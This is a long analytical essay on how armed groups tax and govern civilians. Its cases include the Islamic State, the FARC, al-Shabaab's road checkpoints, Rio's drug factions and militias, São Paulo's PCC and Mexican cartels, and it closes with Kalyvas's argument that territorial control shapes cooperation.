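The Islamic State (ISIS) ruled much of northern Iraq and eastern Syria between 2014 and 2017. It collected zakat at the traditional rates of Islamic law: 2.5% a year on savings and merchandise, 5% on irrigated harvests and 10% on rain-fed ones. It also charged customs duty on lorries, billed shops for services such as electricity and street cleaning, and demanded a special tax from Christians. In Mosul, it took a share of the salaries that the Iraqi government kept paying its employees there until 2015. A zakat office assessed what people owed and gave receipts, and people who refused to pay risked confiscation or prison.

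Nobody knows exactly how much this raised. In 2017 the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation in London estimated that taxes and fees brought in $300–400 million in 2014 and $400–800 million in 2015. It estimated oil revenue for the same years at $150–450 million and $435–550 million.

The Islamic State had oil wells, but it also taxed farmers and shopkeepers, which takes a lot of staff and causes resentment. Mara Revkin, a legal scholar and political scientist, attributes this to ideology and the costs of war in *What Explains Taxation by Resource-Rich Rebels?* (2020). The group claimed to have restored the caliphate, and collecting zakat is one of a caliph's traditional duties. Weiner puts more weight on money in *Armed Group Funding and Adaptation*. He found that the Islamic State raised taxes in Syria as oil prices fell, because it expected taxes to be worth more in the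 long term. Both explanations can be true, since the group could collect zakat as a religious duty and raise its other charges when it ran short.

### The FARC

The FARC's best-known tax was the *gramaje*, a levy on coca, the crop used to make cocaine. Farmers in southern Colombia processed the leaves into a paste and sold it by weight to visiting buyers. From the early 1980s the guerrillas charged the buyers, and in many places the growers too, a share of the price, often around 10%. Coca paste is easy to hide, but the guerrillas controlled the villages where people traded it, so they could decide who was allowed to buy. They charged separately to use laboratories and airstrips.

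In return, the FARC often made buyers pay growers a minimum price and punished those who cheated, much as Gambetta's camorrista did in the Naples horse market. Because coca was illegal, growers could hardly ask a Colombian court to enforce a sale.

Ranchers and other businesses paid a *vacuna*, like the shopkeepers of Medellín. In 2000 the FARC also issued "Law 002", a tax on every person or company worth more than $1 million, and threatened to detain those who did not pay. Many of these people lived in cities where the FARC had no tax collectors, but it could reach them by kidnapping.

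Estimates of the FARC's yearly income from drugs range from a few hundred million dollars to more than $2 billion. The figure depends heavily on whether one thinks the group mainly taxed the trade or ran a large part of it. The Colombian government, which gave some of the highest estimates, had an interest in portraying its enemy as a drug cartel.

### One lorry in Somalia

The evidence on al-Shabaab is much more detailed. *Paying the Price* (Schouten 2023) mapped 204 checkpoints on Somalia's main roads with the help of drivers and traders, because al-Shabaab bans researchers from its territory. The group ran 45 of the checkpoints, and government forces and allied militias ran the rest.

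Checkpoint payments for a lorry carrying 35 tonnes from Mogadishu to Beledweyne, 381 km away, came to about $2,055. Al-Shabaab took half of this at a single checkpoint, and the other half went to 25 checkpoints on the government side.

| Where the money went | Amount | What the driver got |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Shabaab | $1,025 | A receipt, and free passage through any other al-Shabaab checkpoint |
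| Posts in the Mogadishu region | $480 | Passage through each post he paid |
| Posts at Gajla'el | $150 | The same |
| Posts around Beledweyne | $400 | The same |

The two sides charged almost the same, but al-Shabaab's rate was fixed, so the driver could work out the cost before he left. On the government side he had to bargain at one post after another, and clan militias helped staff most of them. Some government posts gave receipts, but drivers on another road said they paid three to five times the amount shown on their receipts. Some drivers took a longer route through al-Shabaab's territory to avoid the government's checkpoints. In 2017 federal forces held 60 lorries and demanded arrears from drivers who had taken that route.

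Al-Shabaab is partly selling drivers protection from itself. It lays mines on tracks they might use to avoid paying, which makes it a racketeer by Tilly's test. But drivers also benefit from not having to pay again every few kilometres, and they would still want that if al-Shabaab were harmless.

The government's posts behave like Olson's roving bandits even though they stay in one place. If one post halved its fee, most of the gain from busier traffic would go to the others, so each has a reason to take what it can. Together they have driven trade away. Checkpoint fees on the 1,600 km road from the northern port of Bosaso to Beledweyne came to only about $1,200 per lorry, partly because al-Shabaab did not tax that route. Transporters in Mogadishu told Schouten that competitors in the north had taken about 70% of their inland trade.

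Drivers pass the cost on to their customers. It is particularly high relative to the value of cheap goods, because government posts usually charge by vehicle size. The driver of a van carrying two tonnes of bananas worth $480 paid $92 to travel 95 km to Mogadishu, including $24 to al-Shabaab.

### How al-Shabaab assesses and collects

Bahadur (2022), in *Terror and Taxes*, analysed 821 al-Shabaab receipts that 19 drivers had kept from journeys between 2015 and 2021. The group taxes road use, merchandise, crops and livestock separately. The tax on merchandise depended on the vehicle and the route, and hardly at all on the cargo. On the road from the port of Kismayo to the Kenyan border, drivers of light and medium lorries paid $90 for transit and $180 for goods, while drivers of the heaviest paid $450 and $975. These rates stayed the same for years, and Bahadur found no driver who had paid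 twice on one journey. One driver got a large discount, possibly because his brother was in al-Shabaab's military wing.

Al-Shabaab also varied its rates by destination. It taxed merchandise going to its own territory at less than half the usual goods rate, and it taxed exports the most. This is consistent with wanting its subjects to prosper, though al-Shabaab may also have wanted to keep food cheap for its fighters.

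Fear of violence keeps al-Shabaab's tax collection costs low. Drivers who avoid a checkpoint may have to pay double, and in June 2018 the group killed six civilians and burned 11 vehicles over unpaid taxes. Such attacks are rare, but fear of them leads many owners to register their vehicles voluntarily, for a fee of $100 to $500. The group also monitors its collectors. They report the serial numbers of their receipts every day, and an internal audit unit checks their accounts.

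Checkpoints also help al-Shabaab tax traders who never pass through them. Its officials ask who owns the goods on a lorry, and if they do not know the trader, the finance department phones to ask about the business, then demands zakat of 2.5% a year on the trader's stock. Al-Shabaab also taxes imports through Mogadishu's port, which the government controls, and stallholders in the city's Bakara market have been paying it $50 to $250 a month, according to African Arguments' *What Al-Shabaab Understands About Somali Authority*.

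Al-Shabaab's total revenue is uncertain. African Arguments cites estimates of $100–150 million a year, while the Hiraal Institute, a Somali think tank, has suggested up to $15 million a month. Bahadur writes that most analysts put checkpoint revenue alone at more than $100 million, which would leave little from other sources if the lower estimates of the total are right. Schouten's conservative figure for three major trade routes is $25 million. Small samples account for some of the disagreement. Bahadur's team counted 88 lorries heading for one checkpoint during one week in July and used that count to estimate revenue of $3.2 million a year. Schouten counts only seven months of traffic on that road because rain makes it impassable, which would reduce the estimate to about $1.9 million.

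### Al-Shabaab's taxes in 2025 and 2026

Al-Shabaab went on the offensive in February 2025 and set up new checkpoints on roads into Mogadishu. The government had ordered businesses in the capital to install security cameras, and al-Shabaab bombed or shot at those that obeyed. There were ten such attacks in October and November 2024 alone, according to the UN Security Council's *Final report of the Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution 2713 (2023)* (2025). The government also threatened to prosecute businesses that paid al-Shabaab, so traders in Mogadishu risked punishment whichever side they obeyed.

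In October 2026 Somalia's intelligence agency said it had killed Abdikarim Horseed, whom it described as al-Shabaab's finance chief from 2014 to 2024 (allAfrica, *Nisa Says Former Al-Shabaab Finance Chief Killed in Joint Operation*, 2026). The group had already replaced him, so his death probably did little to disrupt tax collection. In November the army sent commandos to Middle Shabelle, north of Mogadishu, to stop militants from demanding zakat and a share of the harvest (allAfrica, *Somali Danab Commandos Launch Security Operations in Middle Shabelle Against Al-Shabaab Extortion*, 2026).

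### Does taxation force a ruler to provide services?

A common argument is that a ruler who depends on taxes has to look after taxpayers, while one with oil or diamonds can ignore them. Tilly's history of Europe gives this some support, since rulers who needed money for war had to grant protection in return.

Under military pressure, the Islamic State stopped providing local services in north-eastern Syria and spent its oil and tax money on fighting, according to the European Institute of Peace. It expected to hold the territory for less time, so it had less reason to invest in the people it taxed, as Olson would predict. It is doubtful that income from natural resources has the same effect. In *Revisiting Opportunism in Civil Conflict*, Conrad, Reyes and Stewart (2022) argue that rebels who profit from natural resources may also have good reasons to provide services such as health care.

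Checkpoints weaken the link further. Schouten points out in *Checkpoints, Transnational Trade, and Conflict* that an armed group on a trade route can raise money without controlling much territory or bargaining with the people who live there. The shopper in Beledweyne who ultimately pays the tax cannot negotiate with the man who collects it. Armed groups can even share the proceeds with their enemies. At two checkpoints near Kismayo, al-Shabaab and the regional government's forces took turns collecting taxes for 15 days each.

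Lorry drivers get a service from al-Shabaab, and they are unusually well placed to demand one because they can choose another road or port and have associations that negotiate for them. During the drought of 2022, an association in Mogadishu secured much lower checkpoint fees. A ruler seems to provide services in return for taxes when taxpayers can go elsewhere, or when the ruler expects to profit from their prosperity.

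African Arguments gives al-Shabaab more credit, saying that the group distributed aid funded partly by zakat during the 2017 drought and that nobody reported deaths from starvation in its territory. But al-Shabaab keeps out researchers and aid workers, who would have been the most likely to report such deaths.

### Does paying make a ruler rightful?

Paying taxes to an armed group does not necessarily make people regard it as legitimate. The Hiraal Institute found that most Somali businesspeople paid al-Shabaab but did not see it as legitimate. Among taxpayers based in the cities, only the operators of cargo lorries considered its taxes legitimate, because they got security and safe passage in return; the others thought them illegitimate.

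A shopkeeper in the border town of Dollow told Schouten that if he owed $2,000 in zakat, he would understate the value of his business, pay al-Shabaab $250 and give the rest to poor relatives and neighbours, whom he called "the right people". He accepted zakat as a religious duty but did not think al-Shabaab should collect it.

African Arguments contends that people accept an authority as legitimate when its rules are regular and reliable. Somali drivers value regular rules, and the EUAA contrasts al-Shabaab's fixed charges with the variable bribes at federal checkpoints. But a driver can prefer predictable extortion to unpredictable extortion without thinking that either is legitimate.

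Revkin's research in Mosul comes closer to measuring what people thought of their ruler. She surveyed 1,400 residents and compared those who stayed under the Islamic State with those who left. Those who stayed were more likely to say that its taxes and services were fairer than the Iraqi government's, according to Inkstick. One of them, a school administrator, said the city was "the cleanest I had ever seen it" in the first six months. Most of the people in her sample who left did so in 2015 or later, at least six months after the fighters arrived, so many had time to see how the group governed.

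These results suggest that the quality of government influenced some people's decisions to stay or leave, but they do not show that paying taxes won anyone over. People who stayed for other reasons, such as a lack of money, may later have justified the decision by remembering the Islamic State more kindly. Fear also mattered a great deal, and almost everyone who left mentioned it (The World, 2020).

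Revkin argues in *Does the Islamic State Have a "Social Contract"?* that civilians' cooperation with the Islamic State was closely related to how legitimate they thought its institutions were. But Revkin and Ahram (2020) conclude in *Perspectives on the rebel social contract* that although the group sought assent, civilians' responses mostly suggested domination.

Heavy demands can also destroy a group's support. In Bosaso, some businesses closed or moved away because of extortion by the Islamic State's Somali branch, according to the UN Security Council. In Colombia, huge crowds marched against the FARC in February 2008, largely in anger at kidnapping, which the group used partly to enforce its taxes. Most of the marchers lived in cities the FARC had never governed, so the protests are weak evidence of what coca growers thought.

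In 2022, clans in central Somalia took up arms against al-Shabaab after it kept demanding money, livestock and recruits during a severe drought. Clan militias and the army drove it out of much of the area before disputes between the clans over compensation stalled the campaign. Al-Shabaab does not seem to have become more cautious since. In November 2024 it gathered seven leaders of minority clans in Lower Shabelle and made them provide 100 recruits, $100,000, 100 camels and 300 sheep. By late 2025 it had increased its zakat collection wherever it was present, which again brought it into conflict with local clans.

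## Gangs and cartels that rule beside elected governments: Brazil and Mexico

Al-Shabaab, the FARC and the Islamic State taxed people while fighting the government. Criminal groups in Brazil and Mexico also make rules for civilians, but few of them want to replace the state. As a result, the state and the gangs both use force in the same places. Residents vote and use state schools and clinics, but a gang keeps order and the police seldom stay after they come in.

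In the 2020 Latinobarómetro, a survey of 18 Latin American countries, 46% of respondents said organised criminals, gangs or other armed groups were present in their community. Only 13% said these groups kept order or controlled robberies. Brazil had the highest share, at 25%. Lessing's *Hiding in Plain Sight* uses the 13% figure to estimate that 79 million people live under some form of criminal governance. These figures are rough, because frightened people may have said too little and others may have been thinking of their whole city instead of their own community.

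### Rio's drug factions

Maré, in the north of Rio de Janeiro, is a group of 16 favelas, or informal neighbourhoods, with about 140,000 residents. The political scientist Nicholas Barnes lived in one of them, Nova Holanda, where the local gang belongs to the Comando Vermelho (CV, "Red Command"). The CV is a faction, a prison-based network that links hundreds of neighbourhood gangs.

A gang member whom Barnes calls Severino in *Inside Criminalized Governance* spent most days on the same street corner. An elderly man asked him for help buying medicine, a mother wanted money for nappies, and a woman hoped to resolve a dispute with her husband. Severino handed out small sums, told people whom to see and passed serious problems to his superiors. He had chosen the corner because he could watch the wall of a police battalion and the edge of a rival faction's favela from there.

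Barnes argues that gangs govern because they live in great danger and need residents' obedience and support to survive. Anyone in Nova Holanda could tell the police where to find Severino. Small Wars Journal's 2025 review of the book explains that gangs settle disputes, help the local economy and put on entertainment partly to encourage residents to keep quiet. Bans on theft serve the same purpose, because robbery victims have a reason to call the police, and patrols hurt drug sales.

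Rio's factions have traditionally made their money from those sales rather than from taxing residents. The services they provide are therefore a business expense, and gang leaders in Medellín described their own services in much the same way.

The factions do not protect everybody equally. *The Myth of Personal Security* (Arias and Rodrigues, 2006) found that traffickers were less likely to punish respected, well-connected residents than people on the margins of the community. The Taliban rotated their judges to prevent such favouritism. A gang that depends on its neighbours' silence can't easily prevent it, because the gang has to avoid offending the families whom everyone listens to.

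### Militias

Militias also govern parts of Rio. Their members are mainly police officers, former officers and their associates. They presented themselves as enemies of the drug gangs and charged residents for security. Observatório das Metrópoles (2022) lists their other businesses, including cooking gas, internet, television, transport and housing. Militia-built housing can be dangerous. In 2019 two illegal blocks of flats collapsed in Muzema, a militia area in the west of the city, killing 24 people.

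Over time, militias have turned the protection fee into something closer to a licence, as Ribeiro, Soares and Krenzinger (2022) explain in *Tipos de governança criminal*. A shopkeeper pays the militia for permission to open, which would normally come from the city, rather than just for protection from harm. This benefits the militia because it can keep charging even after it has driven out every thief.

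According to Ribeiro and colleagues, the CV has copied the militias and no longer limits itself to drugs, so the distinction between groups that sell drugs and groups that tax is becoming less clear.

### Why life was calmer under a militia

Ribeiro and colleagues analysed a 2019 survey of 1,211 residents of Maré, where two gangs and a militia each controlled an area. Residents of the three areas were similar in income, education, race and age, but had very different experiences of violence.

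| Share of adults who | First gang's area | Second gang's area | Militia's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were caught in a shooting in the past year | 49.7% | 47.9% | 4.8% |
| Could not freely use public facilities because of violence | 64.6% | 57.0% | 3.9% |
| Had criminals or police invade their home | 19.9% | 10.7% | 1.3% |
| Suffered extortion | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Were often afraid to say what they thought | 31.4% | 33.3% | 22.4% |

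Ribeiro and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the police. In 2018 the police carried out 16 operations in Maré but none in two militia-controlled favelas. In 2019 they carried out 39 operations in Maré, closing schools for 24 days and clinics for 25. In June 2020 a Supreme Court judge restricted raids during the pandemic. Maré had 16 police operations that year, and deaths in them fell from 34 to five. Clashes between armed groups rose from five to 26 but killed 14 people, one fewer than in 2019.

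The militia largely offered residents freedom from police raids, which it could do because of its ties to the police. A militia of police officers selling relief from police violence comes close to being a racketeer by Tilly's test, even if nobody planned the arrangement. Residents still had good reason to prefer it. Ribeiro and colleagues describe them as choosing between two types of tyranny, where people tend to pick the more predictable one.

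The comparison has weaknesses. The militia's area held only 15.5% of Maré's adults, and one of its three favelas had since passed to a gang. The survey also did not establish who committed most of the violence. The extortion figure is surprisingly low for a place where a militia ruled. Some residents may have been afraid to mention the fees, and others may have seen them as ordinary bills.

The results also suggest that the factions were bad at keeping the police away, although tolerating robbery might have led to even more raids. In October 2025 a police operation against the CV in two other groups of favelas killed more than 120 people, including four officers.

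### Who controls Rio now

Rio state's Public Security Institute counted 1,530 communities under armed criminal control in 2025. About 5.2 million people live in them, almost a third of the state's population. *Cinco milhões vivem em áreas dominadas por facções e milícias no Rio* (Abdala, 2026) gives the breakdown below. The last column is each group's recorded gains minus its recorded losses to the others.

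| Group | Communities, 2025 | Residents | Net gain from rivals, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comando Vermelho | 779 | almost 3 million | +54 |
| Militias | 300 | 917,000 | −40 |
| Terceiro Comando Puro | 274 | 915,000 | +17 |
| Amigos dos Amigos | 91 | 222,000 | −31 |

In the other 86 communities, the authorities know an armed group is present but not which one. The 2016 total was lower, at 843 communities and 2.9 million people, but the institute warns that the increase reflects better information and does not prove that criminal groups expanded.

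Researchers at the Fluminense Federal University and the Fogo Cruzado institute produce a separate map, which covers only greater Rio. It showed 4 million people, or 34.9% of the area's population, living under armed groups in 2024, according to Correio da Manhã (2025). The researchers define control as a group extracting money, setting rules and backing them by force, and influence as a group doing so only partially or intermittently. Areas under control held 29.7% of the population, and areas under influence held 5.3%.

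Estimates for a single type of group are much less certain. Fundação Heinrich Böll (2021) cited an earlier version of the map in which militias ruled 2.2 million people in the city of Rio alone, more than twice the official 2025 figure for the whole state. Militias have lost territory since then, but on the newer map the total area under all armed groups has shrunk by only 7.1% since 2020, so much of the difference between the two figures must come from differences in method.

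The militias' losses suggest that offering residents a quieter life does not keep an armed group in power. Correio da Manhã attributes their decline to prosecutors' operations, internal disputes and the loss of leaders. Armed groups in Rio used to grow mainly by moving into areas that nobody controlled, but now more often seize land from each other. Belline (2026), in *Por que as disputas entre grupos armados voltaram a crescer no Rio?*, reports that neighbourhoods in the North Zone had 12 consecutive days of fighting in July 2026.

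Conquest tends to make armed rule harsher. Ribeiro and colleagues compare interviews with two rival gang leaders, who both said that invaders arrive insecure, know nobody and use violence to stop people informing, whereas a local dealer has known the same families since childhood. This account is self-serving, since gangs of local men also treat residents brutally, but it fits what Olson predicts for rulers who may soon lose their territory.

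### Militias and politicians

Militias have better political connections than drug gangs. Two brothers who led the Liga da Justiça, one of the largest militias, were police officers and elected politicians, one on the city council and the other in the state assembly. In 2008 a state legislative inquiry recommended charges against more than 200 people, including politicians.

A militia can offer a politician votes by letting only that politician campaign in its territory. In return, the politician can protect the militia's members from investigation or help legalise its land deals. *Criminal Governance in Latin America in Comparative Perspective* notes that drug gangs may also try to sell access to voters, but that militia-type groups usually have closer ties to politicians and often face less police repression.

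In 2024 a jury convicted two former policemen of killing Marielle Franco, a Rio city councillor, and her driver in 2018. The gunman testified that two brothers, both politicians, had offered him a share in an illegal housing development. Prosecutors charged the brothers with ordering the murder, alleging that they did so because Franco had obstructed their plans for land in militia areas. The brothers denied the charge.

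Fundação Heinrich Böll (2025) argues that armed groups, especially militias, increasingly interfere in political contests. It counted 79 episodes of political violence in greater Rio and the neighbouring Ilha Grande bay in the year to June 2025, the same as the year before. The drug factions have political allies too. In September 2025 police arrested a state deputy on suspicion of working with the CV.

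### São Paulo's prison gang

The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC, "First Command of the Capital") began in São Paulo's prisons in the 1990s and spread to the city's poor outskirts in the early 2000s. It is much less visible there than the CV is in Rio, where gang members stand on corners with rifles. The PCC can rule with a light presence partly because it runs the prisons. A drug dealer who expects to go to jail one day has a strong reason to obey its rules while he is free.

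The PCC's rules restrict killing. Anyone who wants to kill over an insult or a debt is supposed to bring his case to the PCC first. Members hear both sides, sometimes with prisoners joining by mobile phone, and decide on a penalty, which can be death. The hearings can prevent a chain of revenge, because the victim's friends no longer have to punish the killer themselves. *Criminal Governance in Latin America in Comparative Perspective* describes written codes of conduct, jury trials and records of each member's offences.

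São Paulo's homicide rate fell from 66 to under 10 per 100,000 people as the PCC expanded, and Lessing notes that the state still has the lowest rate in Brazil. The simplest explanation is that the PCC became a monopoly. Gangs that no longer fight over territory kill fewer people, and a single organisation can punish members who kill without permission.

Evidence from other places makes this plausible. In El Salvador, homicides fell by half almost overnight after the government negotiated a truce with the gangs, too fast for changes in policing or poverty to explain. Gabriel Feltran and colleagues compared four Brazilian cities and concluded that relations between factions drive the large swings in homicide. In the northern cities of Fortaleza and Manaus, the factions' arrival ended many fights between street gangs but led to extreme violence when the factions went to war with each other.

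The PCC's restraint also depends on its relations with the state. In May 2006 it attacked police stations, buses and prison guards across São Paulo state. Around 500 people died within days, many of them in reprisals by the police and death squads.

The fall in homicides has several rival explanations. It began around 2000, before the PCC had consolidated its hold on the outskirts. In the same period, São Paulo improved its homicide investigations, the share of young men in the population shrank, and some towns on the city's edge made bars close earlier. Brazil also tightened its gun laws nationwide in 2003. The local changes might explain why murders fell so much further in São Paulo than in most of the country, but the national gun laws cannot by themselves.

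The effect of imprisonment on murders is the hardest to separate from that of the PCC. São Paulo locked up many more people, which probably took some killers off the streets. It also gave the prison gang more recruits and more power over anyone who expected to be arrested. Under either explanation, murders would fall as the prisons filled. The PCC probably did not start the decline, but it may well have deepened it and helped keep the murder rate low. Nobody has established how much of the decline it caused.

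The state has benefited from this order without having to agree to it, an example of the symbiosis Lessing describes. That benefit gives officials less reason to remove the gang.

### Paying a Mexican cartel

In *Killing in the Slums* (2020), Magaloni, Franco-Vivanco and Melo classify Rio's criminal groups by whether they fight or collude with officials, whether they abuse or cooperate with residents, and whether they face armed rivals. These distinctions are also useful in Mexico, where people use the word "extortion" for very different arrangements.

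Some victims get nothing for their money. Most of the extortion that Mexicans report to the national victim survey happens by telephone, and a caller who claims to belong to a cartel may control no territory and be unable to protect anyone. In a disputed town, a shopkeeper who pays one group may still face a demand from its rival the next day.

Other payments buy some real protection. Where one cartel is dominant, it can punish thieves and keep other extortionists out, so residents may regard the payment as a fair exchange, according to the summary of earlier research in *The illusion of criminal 'order'* (López García, Lee and Figueroa Mansur, 2025). The paper cites Magaloni and Robles, who found that groups with a local monopoly were more likely to settle disputes, ban robbery, clean streets or hand out food, while groups with rivals concentrated on taking what they could.

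People may lie about paying a cartel or accepting its help, so *Living in Fear* (2019), by Magaloni, Robles and colleagues, used list experiments. Researchers show each respondent a list of experiences and ask only how many apply, not which ones. A random half of the respondents get a list with one extra item, such as paying a criminal group. If the half with the longer list reports an average of 2.2 experiences and the other half reports 2.0, about 20% of people have paid, but nobody has had to admit it. The surveys showed more extortion where cartels were competing and more assistance where one had a monopoly.

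### Two neighbourhoods without water

Two adjacent neighbourhoods of Mexico City, both poor and short of clean water, show how a monopoly can affect residents. In *Deepening Democracy under Criminal Governance?*, Moncada calls them La Yogona and La Soledad.

From 2011 the Tláhuac Cartel controlled the drug trade in La Yogona, reportedly with the cooperation of local police and politicians. One resident compared a cartel leader to Robin Hood because he had paid to pave streets and pavements. But the cartel did not fix the unreliable water supply. In 2019 residents formed an association, and volunteers on each street recorded how long the taps ran and when tanker lorries came. The association took these records to the city's water agency as proof that the agency was delivering less water than it claimed. It also blocked busy junctions to attract the media. The city eventually provided a stable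 supply.

In La Soledad, several gangs fought each other and the police. People were afraid to cross the neighbourhood for meetings, did not know which of their neighbours worked for a gang, and did not organise. Some stole water from each other, and a woman who helped run an educational centre had to put a lock on its rooftop tank.

Moncada attributes the difference to the kind of criminal rule. The paving may have improved the cartel leader's reputation, but calm streets mattered more to residents because they made it safe to organise. Two neighbourhoods are too few to rule out other explanations, such as better local leaders in La Yogona. The calm also depended on the cartel's willingness to tolerate an association that criticised the city but not the cartel.

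### The lime growers of Apatzingán

In the early 2010s, a cartel called the Knights Templar charged lime growers in the valley around Apatzingán, in the western Mexican state of Michoacán, by the kilogram and told them which days they could pick. The crop was easy to tax because growers could not move their trees and the fruit had to reach a packing house by road.

The lime growers had no say over the Knights Templar's terms and could not safely refuse them. They might in principle still have benefited from paying, because limiting the harvest can raise the price of limes, and an armed group can stop growers from secretly picking more than their share. Coca farmers benefited in a similar way when the FARC enforced a minimum price. After the Knights Templar collapsed under pressure from federal forces and armed self-defence groups, smaller organisations fought over the valley and kept collecting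 payments from growers.

A charge per kilogram hurts growers most when limes are cheap. Suppose a group takes two pesos a kilogram. Growers lose a fifth of their revenue when packers pay ten pesos, but half when packers pay four, and at that point they may do better to leave the fruit on the trees. A group that expected to tax the same orchards for twenty years would gain by reducing its charge in a bad season, but a group that might lose control of the road to a rival next month would not.

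In August 2024 many of the valley's packing houses closed in protest at extortion. Bernardo Bravo, who led the growers' association, kept denouncing it publicly until gunmen murdered him in October 2025. Less than two weeks later, a gunman killed Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan, which is the centre of Michoacán's avocado trade. Manzo had demanded tougher action against the cartels.

The federal government sent more troops to Michoacán that November, and Mexico adopted a law that lets prosecutors pursue extortion without a complaint from the victim. The law could help, since very few victims report extortion. But prosecutors still need witnesses, and growers in the valley may be afraid to testify after what happened to Bravo.

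### Food parcels with a logo

Cartels also give people food and other supplies. In 2013 the Gulf Cartel released a video of its members handing out supplies in north-eastern Mexico after a hurricane. Early in the pandemic in 2020, several cartels posted pictures of food parcels marked with their names. Alejandrina Guzmán, a daughter of the imprisoned Sinaloa Cartel leader Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, had her company deliver boxes with his portrait on them to elderly people in Guadalajara. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, Mexico's president at the time, told the cartels to stop killing each other instead of handing out aid.

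One view is that such gifts win the cartel loyalty. Poor families get food the government has failed to provide, and stay silent in return. The other is that the gifts are cheap publicity, which a group uses where it has rivals and wants to look stronger or kinder than they do.

The way cartels gave out the parcels in 2020 fits the publicity view better. A group that wanted a village's silence would have to keep helping the same families, and it would not need to film the handouts, because the families would know who had fed them. A parcel lasts a week or two, but a video of it can reach recruits, rivals and officials across the country. Guadalajara was also the home city of the Sinaloa Cartel's main rival, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. The advertising in this case was partly commercial, since Guzmán's company sold clothes and other goods under her father's name.

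The claim that cartels give gifts mainly in contested areas is weaker. *Living in Fear* found more assistance where one group had a monopoly, and the leader who paved the streets in Tláhuac had little local competition. That research predates the pandemic, so it cannot show where the parcels handed out in 2020 went. Steady local help and filmed handouts may serve different purposes. A cartel that is secure in a neighbourhood can expect to benefit from a paved road for years, while one fighting for a city may gain more from publicity.

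Drug gangs in Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, donate sports equipment, pay utility bills and provide gas stoves. Yet residents rarely ask them to deal with robberies or violence, according to *Varieties of Criminal Governance in Latin American Democracies*. They go to schools, health centres and municipal offices instead. The article attributes this to Uruguay's welfare state and political parties, which give poor neighbourhoods another way to get help. If this explanation is right, gifts bring a gang much less authority when people can get the same things elsewhere.

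### Trust in the government next door

Cartels could damage people's trust in the elected government even if they gain little loyalty from what they provide. López García and colleagues tested this with Mexican data from the 2014 AmericasBarometer and 2020 Latinobarómetro surveys. They weighted the respondents who reported no criminal group nearby to resemble, on average, those who reported one. Respondents with such a group in their neighbourhood trusted the municipal government less, whether the group kept order or extorted people.

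The same researchers examined municipal finances from 2000 to 2020. For each municipality that a criminal group entered, they used municipalities without one to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Local revenue and spending on basic services and infrastructure both fell, which left municipalities more dependent on money from higher levels of government. Places with a single dominant group did no better than places with several. The accounts showed no sign that cartels freed money for schools or drains by keeping order and saving towns the cost of policing, as they could in theory.

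Andres Uribe and colleagues found nearly the opposite across Latin America. People who lived where criminal groups kept order were more satisfied with local government and thought it more responsive. This may be because gangs prefer places with better roads, schools and police stations, where there is more business. Mexico may also differ from the rest of the region. Neither result proves cause and effect, because criminal groups choose where to operate. In Mexico, they may move into towns whose governments are already failing.

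People can also trust their mayor less without becoming loyal to a cartel. A lime grower in Apatzingán can despise the officials who failed to protect Bravo and still hate the men who collect the money.

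## The view that control comes first and civilians bargain within it

When the Knights Templar lost the valley around Apatzingán, the lime growers began paying the smaller groups that replaced them. None of these groups had to win the growers' loyalty first. Political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that in civil wars generally, most civilians cooperate with whichever side controls the place where they live, because it can punish them for refusing and protect them from its enemy.

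Kalyvas's account seriously challenges the view that services earn loyalty. In it, an armed group first drives out its rivals, which produces obedience and also makes it possible to run courts and clinics. A visitor who arrives later and finds people obeying the group may conclude that the services won them over.

### Why information matters

Kalyvas separates what people think from what they do. In Hiep Hoa, a South Vietnamese village, a farmer might sit through a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The Vietcong insurgents would report that 90% of villagers actively supported the revolution, while the village chief would report that more than 95% had voted. Studies Kalyvas cites suggest that only about 5–7% of people are strongly committed to either side in a civil war. Most others have weak preferences and want to survive.

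An armed group can't punish its enemies unless it knows who they are. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with insurgents. Punishing people at random usually backfires, because it drives even loyal villagers towards anyone who can protect them.

Neighbours often know who is helping whom, so armed groups rely on denunciation. Some people inform out of conviction and others to settle a private quarrel. A group cannot check every accusation, but its threats remain credible if its local agents avoid blatant mistakes and people believe it has informers among them.

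Informing on someone is dangerous because that person's family may denounce the informer to the other side. Kalyvas therefore expects people to inform mainly where one side is strong enough to protect them. Where two sides share control of a village equally, few people dare to inform, so there should be little targeted killing. There should also be little where one side has complete control, because hardly anyone risks helping its enemy. Targeted killing should be most common where one side is dominant but the other can still get in. If this is right, a village may be peaceful because everyone believes the threats.

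Control also shields people from the rival group, leads them to expect that the side in charge will win, and allows that side to deliver benefits. In the Mekong Delta, landlords charged lower rents where the Vietcong had firmer control, and much higher rents near main roads and military posts. The Vietcong also carried out land reform where they were strong, which was not necessarily where landlords exploited peasants most.

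Over time, control can even change what people believe. In one small Spanish town, 302 people neglected their Easter religious duties in 1936, but only 58 did so in 1937, after the Nationalists had taken over. Fear probably explains the drop. But the Nationalists also drafted the town's young men, including those from Republican families, and that generation grew up united behind the Nationalist cause, while their parents' generation had been divided.

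### When territory changes hands

Kalyvas collects numerous cases in which people switched sides when a new ruler took over. If they had cooperated mainly out of loyalty, many should have resisted. Peasants in Peru's Ené Valley joined the Maoist group Shining Path after it took control in 1988, then joined militias against it when the army arrived in 1991. An Afghan fighter who had joined the Taliban because they were stronger changed sides in 2001 for the same reason, saying, "I am joining the Northern Alliance because they are stronger now."

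A brief visit from an army is not enough to win civilians' cooperation. When Greek government troops moved into rebel areas of the Peloponnese in early 1949, civilians were surly and suspicious for the first few days. They became much more helpful once they realised the troops intended to stay.

Vietnam's refugee camps are a better test, because opinions and actions diverged there. The government forced many peasants out of their villages, and some came to sympathise with the Vietcong because of how it treated them. Yet the camps never became a serious security problem, and most refugees cooperated with the authorities who controlled them.

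Stories about people who changed sides are easy to collect, and many of Kalyvas's come from soldiers, officials and journalists who could not know what civilians really thought. An army may also control a valley because the people there helped it. Kalyvas accepts that cooperation and control reinforce each other, but he points to geography, which does not depend on political opinion, as evidence that control often comes first. Governments tend to hold cities even where most residents oppose them, and rebels tend to hold mountains even where local people dislike them.

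He also thinks grievances matter. Thousands of Mozambicans joined Renamo because it let them destroy the unpopular new villages the government had created, but they joined only after Renamo had shut out the army. Tanzanians disliked their own government's new villages just as much, but their anger did not lead to an insurgency because no insurgent group challenged the state there.

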